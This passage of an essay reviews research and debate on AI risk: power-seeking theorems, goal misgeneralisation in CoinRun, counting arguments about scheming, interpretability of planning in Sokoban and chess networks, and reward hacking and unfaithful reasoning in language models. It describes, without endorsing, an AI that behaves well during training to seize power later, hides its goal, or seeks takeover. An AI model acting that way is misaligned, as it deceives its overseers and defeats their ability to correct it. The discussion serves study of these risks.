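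Optimality isn't essential. Suppose the agent in the example finds the best of the four end states only 70% of the time and otherwise picks one of the four at random. It still avoids shutdown 75% of the time. An agent that always picked at random would do the same, so the 75% reflects the number of options more than any skill in pursuing a goal.

It is less clear whether a trained system aims for its reward at all. Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) predicts power-seeking for most reward settings only insofar as learned policies optimise the reward they were trained on. In 2021 he told the podcast AXRP that maximising an objective seemed an "unnatural or improper frame" for producing the properties people want from a transformative AI. His post about the original theorem on his website, turntrout, includes the remark "Reward chisels circuits into the AI."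 He also writes on the site that he now considers the focus on optimal policies "misleading as an alignment frame", though he thinks the retargetability paper might apply to realistic agents.

Turner argues that reward changes a system during training but need not become the finished system's goal. The GenProg program that returns an empty list is a clear example. It exists because of its test score, but it has no goal of passing tests and would still return an empty list if someone changed the tests. The power-seeking theorem applies to evolved or trained systems only if they have become optimisers themselves, and the cases of evolved code provide no evidence of that.

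### Would a capable agent pursue power?

Philosophers have also questioned the inference that agents will do something because it would be useful to them. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad argues that Bostrom's statement conflates the claim that certain things would help agents achieve their goals with the claim that agents will pursue those things. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) develops the same objection. It argues that agents have several goals and are not always willing to sacrifice the others to pursue one, so predicting catastrophe requires showing that an AI would be willing to disempower humanity completely to gain power.

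This is a good objection to drawing the conclusion directly from the theorem. It is a weaker objection to the theorem itself, because a single reward function can represent many goals, including concern for people. An AI with that concern would have one of the reward functions that don't favour taking over. The question is again how likely developers are to produce such an AI through training.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tested instrumental convergence by imagining an agent whose desires are chosen at random. He found that it would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping its present desires. In comments on a draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, he explained that the agent is more likely to make choices that open up more options later because more possible plans begin with them, but less likely to make them because their results are less predictable.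 He did not know which effect would be stronger in a given case.

Bales and colleagues object that Gallow's negative results assume random desires, while human intentions, technology and training data will limit the goals of real AI systems. Gallow's favourable results also assume random desires. He has asked critics who dislike his way of choosing desires to propose a better one, but nobody can do that with much confidence without knowing what goals training tends to produce.

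Other critics have challenged particular items on the list. Peter Salib argues that an AI might avoid improving itself because it could not control the goals of its improved successor. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), by Southan, Ward and Semler, argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Nathaniel Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* objects that the argument relies on an unexplained idea of "promoting" a goal, and finds that two leading accounts of that idea don't support the conclusion that AI would be dangerous.

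Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon instead object to combining orthogonality with the claim that AI threatens humanity. They accept that skill at achieving goals might go with any goal. But they think an AI would threaten humanity only if it had general intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on ethics and on its own goals. They argue that a machine intelligent enough to take over the world to win at Go should also be able to work out that killing everyone is wrong.

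Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the machine could understand the ethical question without changing its goal. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible might consider whether to protect ecosystems instead. It would judge the change by the number of paperclips, because it has no other standard. Switching would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it would keep its goal. Häggström allows for exceptions, such as a stronger AI that threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the first one changes its goal. He also admits that the reply is less secure if there are objective moral truths.

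Häggström's reply works for an agent that judges everything by a single final goal, which is how he defines his paperclip maximiser. People don't judge everything that way, and a network that learned from human writing might not either. But Müller and Cannon can't rely on reflection to make a capable system safe because, as Bales and colleagues point out, people have threatened large parts of humanity without the ethical self-examination that Müller and Cannon describe.

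Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds at least some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but doubts that it predicts much, because one can't always rank options by power without knowing what the agent wants. For example, a mine is more useful than a laboratory to an agent that wants metal, but less useful to one that wants a vaccine. The claim predicts more about an agent with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, since an agent that controls everything has both the mine and the laboratory. If Tarsney is right, the claim is least informative about weak systems like GenProg, which researchers can safely study, and most informative about systems strong enough to take over.

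## CoinRun: a network that learned the wrong goal

Researchers can test whether training produces the goal that developers intended, at least in small systems. The best-known test uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and must pass monsters and other hazards to reach a coin. Karl Cobbe and colleagues introduced the game in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) to measure how well agents trained on some levels could play new ones.

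In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a neural network to play CoinRun from the pixels on the screen. The agent got 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. It trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels, and in every level the coin lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then put the coin in random places in new levels. The agent still dodged the monsters, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

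Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. An agent that kept running into monsters would also have failed, but through lack of skill. They consider goal misgeneralisation potentially more dangerous, because a capable agent can use its skills to do things that an incompetent one could do only by accident.

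An agent that ignores the coin still runs into it often, because many coins lie on the way to the end. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment with 50,000 test levels, and their agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. A program that only moved right, with random jumps, got it in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues think the agent's small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and not getting stuck. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the end wall with the coin in plain view behind it. Langosco and colleagues compared their agent with one that couldn't see the coin at all. Theirs missed the coin less often, so the coin may have had a slight influence.

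The reward was correct, since the designers wanted the agent to get the coin and rewarded it only for that. The agent scored badly on this sound measure, whereas in the GenProg cases a faulty test gave a bad program a perfect score. The problem was that getting the coin and reaching the end always went together in the training levels, so the agent earned the same reward whichever goal it pursued.

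A program that searched through possible moves, with the 10-point rule written into it, would head for the coin wherever it was. CoinRun therefore supports Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that growing a system through training can give it a goal nobody chose. The failure comes from learning a goal from examples instead of having it written in, so it is not specific to neural networks. Evolving ordinary code on the same levels might well produce a program that always moves right, because such a program is very short.

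### What the agent was aiming at

Langosco and colleagues' network had two outputs, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated how much reward was still to come. Training used the critic's estimates to improve the actor. Across 950 images, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference.

They then replaced the end wall with one that the agent could pass through. The critic's estimate was highest just to the left of the wall, so an agent guided by it would have stopped there or come back. The actor went through the wall and kept moving right in all 114 cases. So one network had learned two different substitutes for the coin, "reach the wall" in the critic and "move right" in the actor.

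It is reasonable to ask whether an agent that only moves right has a goal at all. The formal definition in the paper compares two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes:

p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) × η(d)

The first number is the probability that an agent pursuing a goal R would take this path, summed over many possible goals and weighted by how plausible each goal was beforehand. The second is the same sum over many possible devices d, which are fixed rules for responding to what is in front of the agent. An agent has misgeneralised its goal if it earns little reward and, on average, the first number is larger than the second.

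Langosco and colleagues tested the method on artificial paths through a 20-by-20 grid. When a path led efficiently to the place where the goal used to be, the method gave a 99.99% probability that it came from a goal-directed agent. When a path wandered at random until it met a memorised route, the probability was about 7%. The calculation quickly becomes impractical for larger environments, and it covers only behaviour. The researchers say explicitly that they have not shown that the CoinRun agent is a mesa-optimiser, a system that searches internally for good outcomes.

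### How much variety the agent needed

Langosco and colleagues reduced the failure by placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. The agent then went for the coin much more often, and in an early version of their results, the rate at which it ran past the coin to the end of the level fell to roughly a third. Randomising the coin's position in more levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, reports that placing coins in the rightmost 20% of the level was enough to teach an agent to find coins anywhere.

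The problem was harder to fix in other games. In one, a mouse trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. When the cheese was placed at random within a region around the corner during training, the mouse still relied on location until the region was quite large.

In another game, the agent collected keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When the researchers tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests, it treated keys almost as an end in themselves and went out of its way to gather more than it could use. It sometimes even tried to reach the corner of the screen, where the game displayed the keys it already had.

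In a third experiment, an agent that had learned to find a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases. Neither choice is obviously wrong, because the training did not establish whether colour or shape mattered. Developers can fix this kind of ambiguity only if they notice it.

Armstrong and colleagues had their agent explore 50 levels with the coin in random places and no rewards, then form two hypotheses about what the reward had been for. A person looked at a picture illustrating each hypothesis and picked the coin. After further training, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels, or 65.42% if it had to pursue both hypotheses without the person's answer. The result is encouraging but hard for others to check, because the method belongs to their company, Aligned AI. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies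 the choice of training levels. Regret is the gap between the best possible score and the agent's own, so training on high-regret levels should expose an agent that ignores the real goal. Its tests also used small maze agents.

### The counting argument

CoinRun had one obvious wrong goal, but many people who worry about advanced AI think there will usually be a huge number of them. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) gives the general form of their argument, which is that if a process draws from a space with many more Xs than Ys, and there is no strong reason to expect a Y, it will probably produce an X. Applied to goals, the argument is that a vast number of goals would lead to good behaviour in training but the developers intended only a few of them, so training will probably produce one of the others.

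The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined a version of this argument that concerns scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can gain power later. An AI that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to behave well, but a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well for now would serve nearly all of them. So there are more possible schemers than non-schemers.

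Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reply, in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, that the same reasoning would show that neural networks never learn anything useful. They take the example of a network that learns to add two numbers below 10,000. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to assign an answer to every pair is

19,999^100,000,000

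This number has about 430 million digits. Showing the network 992 correct sums fixes only 992 of the answers. Almost all the remaining assignments give wrong answers to nearly every new sum. Networks trained on this problem generalise, even though a counting argument would imply that they will memorise their examples and fail on everything else.

The random-label experiments had already shown that networks can memorise, and bad solutions can be very close to good ones. Tom Goldstein and colleagues found such bad solutions by rewarding an image classifier for mistakes on new pictures. The resulting networks were almost perfect on their training examples but no better than chance on new ones, and many had weights close to those of a normally trained network that got 98.5% of new pictures right. Belrose and Pope blame the counting argument's failure on the principle of indifference, the rule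 that every possibility should get the same probability when there is no reason to favour any. They conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less.

Carlsmith defends a looser version of the argument. He replies that someone who knew nothing about how networks behave in practice should have given a "hefty" probability to their failing to generalise. The guess turned out to be wrong, but it was reasonable. On this view, counting gives a starting point, and moving away from it requires evidence specifically about goals.

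Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, thinks Belrose and Pope should have counted settings of the weights, which training chooses among, instead of possible patterns of behaviour. A simple pattern corresponds to many more settings than a complicated one. Suppose, for example, that a program has 100 bits. If a rule for adding takes 20 of them, the other 80 can be anything, which gives 2⁸⁰ programs that add correctly. If memorising the examples takes 60 bits, only 40 are free, which gives 2⁴⁰ programs that memorise. Programs that use the rule outnumber those that memorise by about a trillion to one, so this way of counting predicts that the network will generalise.

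This rescues the method, but it makes the conclusion about goals depend on a bias towards simplicity, which the AlexNet experiments also suggest. The network in CoinRun probably learned "move right" because it is simpler than "find the coin and go to it", not because wrong goals outnumbered right ones. Real neural networks are also much harder to count than 100-bit programs, and Hubinger himself says that nobody understands their weights well enough to do it properly. Belrose agrees that networks favour simple functions in some sense, but would be shocked if that preference had anything to do with the length of the shortest program.

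### Davis's criticism of the book

Zack Davis, who writes about AI risk on the forum LessWrong, makes a related criticism of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's online supplement gives this reason why an AI would steer towards something other than what its makers trained it to steer towards: "Because there are many ways to perform well in training." Davis objects that this ignores the bias towards simple functions, and he cites the 2% result. An enormous number of strange rules would fit the training levels with randomly placed coins, such as going for the coin only in levels that look like those few and running right in all the others, but the agent learned to go for the coin in general.

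Davis argues that "there are many ways" is not the reason an AI might learn the wrong goal. He does not conclude that AI is safe. The simplest goal that fits the training may still be one that nobody wants, as it was before the researchers added randomly placed coins.

One reply was that even among simple solutions, those that generalise badly vastly outnumber those that generalise well. Davis asked why, in that case, people can use deep learning for anything. For example, language models follow instructions in languages that hardly appear in their instruction training, as their developers wanted, even though the training data didn't guarantee it.

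Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, gave a better reply. An AI that understands its situation could have any goal and still give the right answers in training, because doing so keeps it in a position to pursue that goal later. More varied training would not expose it. If the CoinRun agent had been like this, it would have collected the randomly placed coins for as long as the researchers were testing it. Byrnes adds that the CoinRun agents are far from capable of such scheming, and he is not sure it is a good way to think about current language models either. The reply led Davis to lower his rating of Belrose and Pope's essay.

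The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether the system knows it is in training. If it doesn't, the 2% result suggests that developers can correct a wrong goal with a small change to training once they find a situation that reveals it. Good behaviour in training is much weaker evidence of a good goal when the system knows it is being trained.

Belrose and Pope have another reason to doubt that such a system would arise. They regard a goal as a summary of behaviour, not as a separate part of the machine that training has to fill with the right contents. Their example is a frog that snaps at flies. Flies are usually the only small black dots around, so it makes no practical difference whether the frog is after flies or dots. Natural selection only had to produce frogs that behaved well in the situations they were likely to meet.

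CoinRun shows the limits of this. The agent behaved well during training, and it didn't matter whether it was pursuing the coin or the end of the level until researchers moved the coin. Belrose and Pope could fairly answer that the researchers did this on purpose. But developers also use AI systems in situations that training did not cover, and they do not always know which differences from training will matter.

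### Whether reward becomes the goal

CoinRun fits well with Turner's claim that reward need not become a system's goal ("reward is not the optimization target"). The agent never saw the 10 points on the screen. They only reinforced the moves that had led to the coin, most of which were to the right, so the network didn't need an internal concept of reward. The wall that the agent could pass through provides the clearest evidence, because the actor moved away from the place where the same network predicted the most reward.

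If Turner is right, an AI is less likely to do what many people fear, which is to try to seize control of whatever produces its reward to get as much reward as possible. But it is also harder to predict what the AI will do, because a developer who designs a perfect reward can't assume that the system will pursue it. The CoinRun agent pursued neither the reward nor what its designers wanted.

Turner has used the same idea against predictions of scheming. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he argues that just enlarging networks, pretraining them and adding a little reinforcement learning from human feedback will not plausibly produce a schemer. He explicitly excludes systems deliberately trained to be agentic and autonomous, which is a large exception now that developers train their leading models to complete long tasks.

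In the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, one of Turner's critics asked whether he expected AI systems to avoid reasoning towards goals even if people trained them directly on tasks that require it. The critic accepted that models don't always come to value what their training rewards, but thought that they might was obviously a possibility to take seriously. This seems right. Turner's account doesn't rule it out, particularly for a model that, unlike the CoinRun agent, was trained on text about reinforcement learning and can work out how its developers score it.

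### The comparison with evolution

Langosco and colleagues use the same comparison with natural selection as Yudkowsky and Soares. People care more about food and love than about having as many descendants as possible, perhaps because food and love are easier to learn to pursue and bring rewards more often.

Pope argues in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* that we can learn almost nothing about training an AI from the comparison with evolution. Evolution influenced people's values only indirectly, by changing how the brain learns and which experiences its built-in circuits reward. Each person's values then formed over a lifetime. Our ancestors also had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not make them value it. Gradient descent, by contrast, acts directly on the network that makes the decisions, and a language model will presumably have a concept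 of human values while it is still being trained.

He explains the taste for ice cream, Yudkowsky's usual example, without appealing to any mysterious failure. Sugar and fat activate the brain's reward circuits, so eating ice cream rewards people and they come to want more. His lesson for developers is "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions", though he grants that this is not easy.

CoinRun is a good counterexample to that lesson. The agent learned the wrong goal even though it was never rewarded for a bad action, since running to the right was correct in every training level. Gradient descent's direct access to the network's weights did not prevent the mistake.

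The experiment fits the rest of Pope's argument better, as well as Kraus's point that evolution had no engineer, because Langosco and colleagues could see what had gone wrong, change a few levels and train again. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has suggested that animal breeding is a better comparison than natural selection. He thinks that people bred for friendliness and obedience would quite likely be friendly and obedient across the present range of human behaviour, though this might break down far beyond current human abilities. That still leaves the danger Yudkowsky and Soares describe, in systems much more capable than the ones their makers could test, but it counts against the idea that training is bound to go wrong long before then.

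*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticises Yudkowsky and Soares for supporting their thesis with the analogy to evolution instead of evidence, and for not offering a theory that data could refute. The criticism of the analogy is fair. But CoinRun did test part of the thesis, and showed that training with a correct reward can produce a capable system that pursues something else. The experiment cannot establish how often this happens in systems whose training is far more varied.

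### Experiments on larger models

A language model might avoid the CoinRun agent's mistake because it has already learned from human text what a coin is and what people usually want, so it need not rely on whatever rule happens to fit the rewards. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) comes close to testing this. Its training questions were multiple choice, and the correct answer was always option A, so the training signal was correct, as in CoinRun. The model still learned to choose by position, and its behaviour also changed on kinds of data that were not part of the training.

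This counts against the hope that a model will pursue the intended goal because it has the relevant concept, since any competent language model can already tell the right answer from the first one. But "always A" is a very crude pattern, which a developer would normally remove by shuffling the answers, much as randomly placed coins did in CoinRun. Picking an option is also very different from pursuing a goal over weeks, so the result is better evidence of how training can go wrong than of how dangerous the outcome would be.

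Reading a model's reasoning might help developers find such patterns. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues put worked examples in a prompt and arranged them so that the answer was always A. Models then argued for A on new questions without mentioning the pattern, and their accuracy fell by up to 36%. In a 2026 study, Young gave misleading hints to models that write out their thinking before they answer. When a model followed the hint, it mentioned the hint only in its thinking in 55.4% of cases and only in its answer in 0.5%. A developer who saw only the answers would have missed most of the cases where the thinking mentioned the hint, although the thinking may be incomplete too.

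None of these experiments involves the kind of system that Byrnes describes, which knows it is in training and hides its goal. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey by researchers at Peking University and elsewhere, lists goal misgeneralisation among the causes of deception, along with imitation of training data and badly specified rewards. That is plausible, but a system must also be able to plan before it can deceive anyone to achieve a goal, and an agent that always moves right doesn't need to plan.

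## The Sokoban agent: a network that learned to plan

Sokoban is a better test than CoinRun of whether a network can learn to plan. The player walks around a small grid and pushes boxes onto marked targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner that isn't a target is stuck there, and the level becomes impossible to finish.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a neural network on 900,000 four-box Sokoban levels. The network earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for pushing a box onto a target, and it lost 1 for pushing a box off a target and a small amount for every step. Unlike AlphaZero, it had no access to the rules of the game and no search algorithm written by programmers.

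The network has three layers, and each stores 32 numbers for every square of the grid. It updates a square's numbers by combining them with those of the neighbouring squares, using the same weights everywhere on the grid. It runs through the three layers three times before each move and carries the numbers over to the next move, so it can continue an earlier calculation.

After a billion steps of training, the network solved 99% of the test levels. Three networks designed specifically for planning solved 84%, 57% and 56%. This fits Sutton's Bitter Lesson, but the network's design still mattered, because a recurrent network that didn't keep the grid layout in its memory solved only 74%.

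### Time to think

A network that only reacts to what it sees should gain nothing from looking at the same picture for longer. Guez and colleagues made the trained agent stand still for up to 10 steps at the start of each level, and its results on medium-difficulty levels improved by about 5%. They counted this improvement, the agent's ability to learn from few levels and its ability to handle unfamiliar ones as signs of planning. For example, it did only slightly worse on levels with seven boxes, which were unfamiliar to it.

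The agent also learned to give itself this extra time. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, retrained the network and noticed that it sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, usually near the start of a level. When they forced it to wait for six steps first, about 75% of the early circling disappeared. They also trained versions that were penalised less for standing still than for moving. These agents stood still more, but their total stalling time stayed roughly the same.

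In this version of the game, the agent lost 0.1 points per step. Stalling for six steps was worthwhile because it lost only 0.6 points, while jamming a box early could lose the 10 points for finishing. Stalling is a small, harmless example of an intermediate aim that helps with the final one, and nobody rewarded it directly. Training could have produced it without the network representing time as useful, if the network only learned to hold off pushing boxes while its plan was unsettled.

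### Reading the plan and changing it

A large collection of rules of thumb could also produce behaviour that looks like planning. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) therefore count an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts.

To look for plans, they trained probes, which are simple classifiers that try to read a particular fact from a network's internal numbers. One probe predicted, for each square, in which direction the agent would next push a box off it, if at all. Another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. A probe gives each possible answer k a score

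score(k) = w_k · g

where g is the list of 32 numbers for the square in one layer and w_k is a list of 32 weights. The answer with the highest score wins. A calculation this simple can't solve a Sokoban puzzle, so if it predicts the agent's moves well, the network has already done the work. Probes that saw only the picture of the level did much worse.

The predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn on the grid as arrows. These routes became more accurate while the agent stood still. In some levels, the agent seemed to start with an obvious route, then replace it with a longer one when the first turned out to be blocked.

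Bush and colleagues then changed the agent's plan. In levels with a short route and a long one, they added the weights for "never" to the numbers for squares on the short route, and also added the weights for the direction that led onto the long route. Doing this in the third layer made the agent choose the long route in 98.8% of levels where the choice was about its own path and 80.6% where it was about a box's path. Adding random numbers of a similar size worked in 27.8% and 4.1% of levels, respectively.

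### Predicting is not causing

A probe may read something that correlates with the agent's decision but doesn't contribute to it, just as a barometer predicts rain without causing it. Taufeeque and colleagues tested for this on hard levels by using each probe to edit the network's numbers and checking whether the agent's action changed to match the edit.

| What the probe predicts | Prediction score (out of 100) | Edits that worked, average | Edits that worked, best case |
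|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of box pushes | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent's own moves | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The best case counts an edit as successful if the agent followed any alternative direction that didn't obviously jam a box. Three of the four probes were far better at predicting the agent's behaviour than at changing it. The prediction scores alone might suggest that the network first picks a box and then acts on that choice, but the edits give little support for this.

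In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) looked directly for the parts of the network that cause the agent's actions. The network's three layers store a total of 96 numbers for each square. Each of the 96 forms a map of the grid, called a channel. The team inspected every channel by hand and found that 59 of them hold parts of a path. If a "box right" channel is high at some square, the agent will push a box right from there. When the team edited the channels for box movement, the agent's action changed as intended 86.3% of the time, slightly more often than with the best probe. For the agent's own moves, editing the channels worked 53.2% of the time, against 20.7% with the probe. The team explains that the probes had also put weight on channels that were correlated with the plan but didn't drive it.

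Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by only 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for 37 path channels picked at random.

### How the network builds a path

Small grids of weights, called kernels, build the path. Some kernels mark the squares next to boxes and targets. Extension kernels then lengthen each mark one square at a time, forwards from the box and backwards from the target, until the two ends meet. Kernels that continue the path in a straight line are stronger than those that turn a corner, so the network explores straight routes first.

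Walls add negative values to the path channels. If a path runs into a wall, the same extension kernels carry the negative value back along the path and erase it, which leaves room for an alternative. In one test, the team made the negative values at a wall positive, and the network planned a route straight through it. When two directions compete on the same square, each weakens the other until the stronger wins. The network also has separate channels for moves it will make much later, so it can store plans for two boxes that must cross the same square in different directions.

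Taufeeque and colleagues interpret a path's strength as a learned estimate of its value, since targets raise it, obstacles lower it and the agent follows the strongest path. But this estimate doesn't quite match what the designers rewarded, because the agent lost points for every step. A longer path should therefore have a lower value, yet a path's strength doesn't account for its length. The agent normally picks short routes because they are usually the first to connect.

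The team separated the two in a level with one route of 13 steps and another of 7. When they started the network with both routes missing two squares, it chose the 13-step route. When the 13-step route was missing three squares and the 7-step route two, it chose the 7-step route. As in CoinRun, the agent had learned a substitute that matched the intended standard during training, though this substitute does no harm.

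### Whether the agent is a mesa-optimiser

Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term "mesa-optimiser" in 2019. At the time, nobody had a clear example of an agent that pursued a goal through internal reasoning it had learned. Taufeeque and colleagues say the Sokoban agent is such an agent. It has a plan, a way of building and discarding paths, and a learned standard for choosing between them, and editing these parts changes what it does.

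The claim is reasonable, but whether it holds depends on how strictly one defines search. In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues tentatively concluded that the network does not generate several plans, score them and keep the best. They could not find a stored value for each plan. The thinking time a level needed was also unrelated to how many positions A*, a standard search algorithm, examined. The mechanism they later found compares alternatives square by square, without first completing several plans. I would count that as internal optimisation, though it is quite different from a chess program's search.

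Much is still unexplained, including how the agent switches between boxes and why moving it by one square sometimes changes its plan. The team also couldn't label 21 of the channels. But they found the same main mechanisms in four more networks that they trained separately, so the result isn't an accident of one training run. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a different kind of network that plays Sokoban.

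These studies weaken Conjecture's description of neural networks as a blob of numbers. Researchers worked out a good part of a planning method they had not written, and used what they learned to help the agent solve much larger levels than it had trained on. But the network has only 1.29 million weights, and GPT-3 has more than 100,000 times as many. The work was also easier in Sokoban because the researchers knew in advance what a plan would look like and where on the grid to look for it.

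### Look-ahead in a chess network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied Leela Chess Zero's network without the program's search. It used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not, since those were more likely to require thinking ahead.

The network is a transformer that treats each square of the board like a token. The researchers made a small change to a position, such as removing a piece, and ran the network on both versions. They then copied its internal numbers for one square from the altered run into the original run. If the network's output changed, those numbers had affected it.

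The square where the player would move after the opponent's reply had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of move. Replacing the numbers for that square in a middle layer had an average effect equivalent to lowering the probability of the correct move from 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any unrelated square was, on average, roughly equivalent to a fall from 50% to 37%. One part of the network passed information from that later square back to the square of the first move. A probe could predict the player's move after the opponent's reply with 92% accuracy.

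This shows that the network represents a future move and uses it, but not that it compares several lines of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that it considers alternatives and can process positions up to seven moves ahead. How it looks ahead varies a lot between positions.

A network can also look ahead correctly and then play something else. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) converted the internal numbers at each layer of the same network into a choice of move, as if that layer were the last. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, a middle layer chose the right move but the network's final output was a different one. The look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues found still worked in these positions. Most of the missed solutions involved sacrificing a piece, and the network usually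 played a quiet move instead.

Sandmann and colleagues found that the network's later layers favoured safe play, which is presumably sound in most chess positions. When they shifted the network's internal numbers away from this preference, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. Even without that change, its estimate of who was winning was more favourable for the correct move than for the one it played in 97% of cases. The CoinRun network was similarly split between the part that predicted reward and the part that chose moves.

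So if researchers find a plan inside a network, they can't assume that the network will follow it. They also can't assume that a network that gives a wrong answer is unable to solve the problem. A safety test that checks only outputs could miss an ability that a small change would bring out.

### Planning and learning inside language models

In March 2025, Anthropic published a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its smaller language models, which included a test on rhyming couplets. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Internal features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active before the model wrote any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a sensible line ending in "green".

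This passes the same kind of causal test as the Sokoban agent did. The model had picked a word several words ahead and written a line to reach it. Training on text prediction alone can encourage this, because a network that has already worked out the rhyme can predict the rest of a line of verse more easily. But Anthropic had also trained the model in other ways after pretraining, so the experiment doesn't show which training was responsible.

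Johannes von Oswald and colleagues (2023) studied another kind of internal optimisation. They gave small transformers pairs of numbers, x and y, related by a simple rule, then asked for the y for a new x. The rule changed from one prompt to the next, so the network had to infer it from the examples, as in few-shot learning.

One way to do this is gradient descent. Suppose the rule has the form y = Wx. Starting from W = 0, one step of size η gives

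W = η Σ yᵢxᵢ

so the prediction for a new x is η Σ yᵢ(xᵢx). A simplified attention layer can calculate this directly, by comparing the new x with each earlier one and adding up the earlier answers in proportion. If the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4) and η is 0.1, the first step gives W = 1, and further steps give 1.5 and 1.75, which approach the correct value of 2. Von Oswald and colleagues showed that each layer can carry out one such step, and that the networks they trained behaved very much as if they did.

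This is optimisation inside a trained network, but it only improves a prediction. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that it isn't the behaviour of an agent. It may not describe large language models well either. Lingfeng Shen and colleagues (2023) found that the order of the examples affected a real language model learning from its prompt differently from how it affected gradient descent.

These networks have all learned to do something like planning or optimisation, but they differ in whether a goal is involved.

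| Network | What training rewarded | What it works out internally | Does it have a goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban agent | Boxes on targets | Routes for boxes | Yes, within the puzzle |
| Leela's network | Matching the moves that a search preferred | Future moves | Only indirectly, because the search was trying to win |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Predicting text, then further training | A rhyme for the end of a line | Only a short-term one, to complete the rhyme |
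| Von Oswald's transformers | Predicting the next answer | A rule that fits the examples | No, beyond a smaller error |

Only the Sokoban agent learned to plan by being rewarded for outcomes in its environment. Internal planning therefore does not by itself show that a network has a goal of its own, and networks can learn to plan without being trained on outcomes.

### Whether agents need agent-like insides

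Nobody knows whether the language-model agents now deployed contain anything like the Sokoban agent's planner. Taufeeque and colleagues consider it unresolved whether such agents internally optimise for a goal. But an agent may be dangerous even without a hidden planner. If a language model writes down several options, considers their consequences and picks one, it is searching in plain text. Developers can read that text, though Young's experiments with misleading hints suggest that it may leave out some of what influenced the answer.

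Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at MIRI, asked in 2019 whether agent-like behaviour implies an agent-like architecture. The simplest counterexample is a huge table that lists a good action for every situation. It would act like an agent without planning anything, although something would have to work out the entries first.

Such a table quickly becomes too large. Four boxes and a player can be placed on an empty 8-by-8 board in about 38 million ways, without counting different walls and targets. The Sokoban network has 1.29 million weights and can solve levels it has never seen, so it has to work out most of its answers as it plays. This suggests that a small network facing many different situations tends to develop some kind of planner. But this argument is based on one game, and a network with enough useful rules of thumb might do nearly as well.

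The answer matters to people trying to make such agents safe, though it doesn't affect Yudkowsky's argument about strong steering. If strong agents must contain a recognisable plan and a standard for choosing it, researchers may be able to find and change these parts, as they did in the Sokoban agent. But there may be no single goal to correct in an agent whose behaviour comes from thousands of separate habits.

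## Emergent misalignment: harmful behaviour from imitation alone

Training rewarded the CoinRun and Sokoban agents for results in a game, but emergent misalignment appears without any such reward. It happens when a language model is trained to imitate one narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code, and then gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. This makes it the strongest case for attributing the danger to neural networks rather than to the pursuit of goals.

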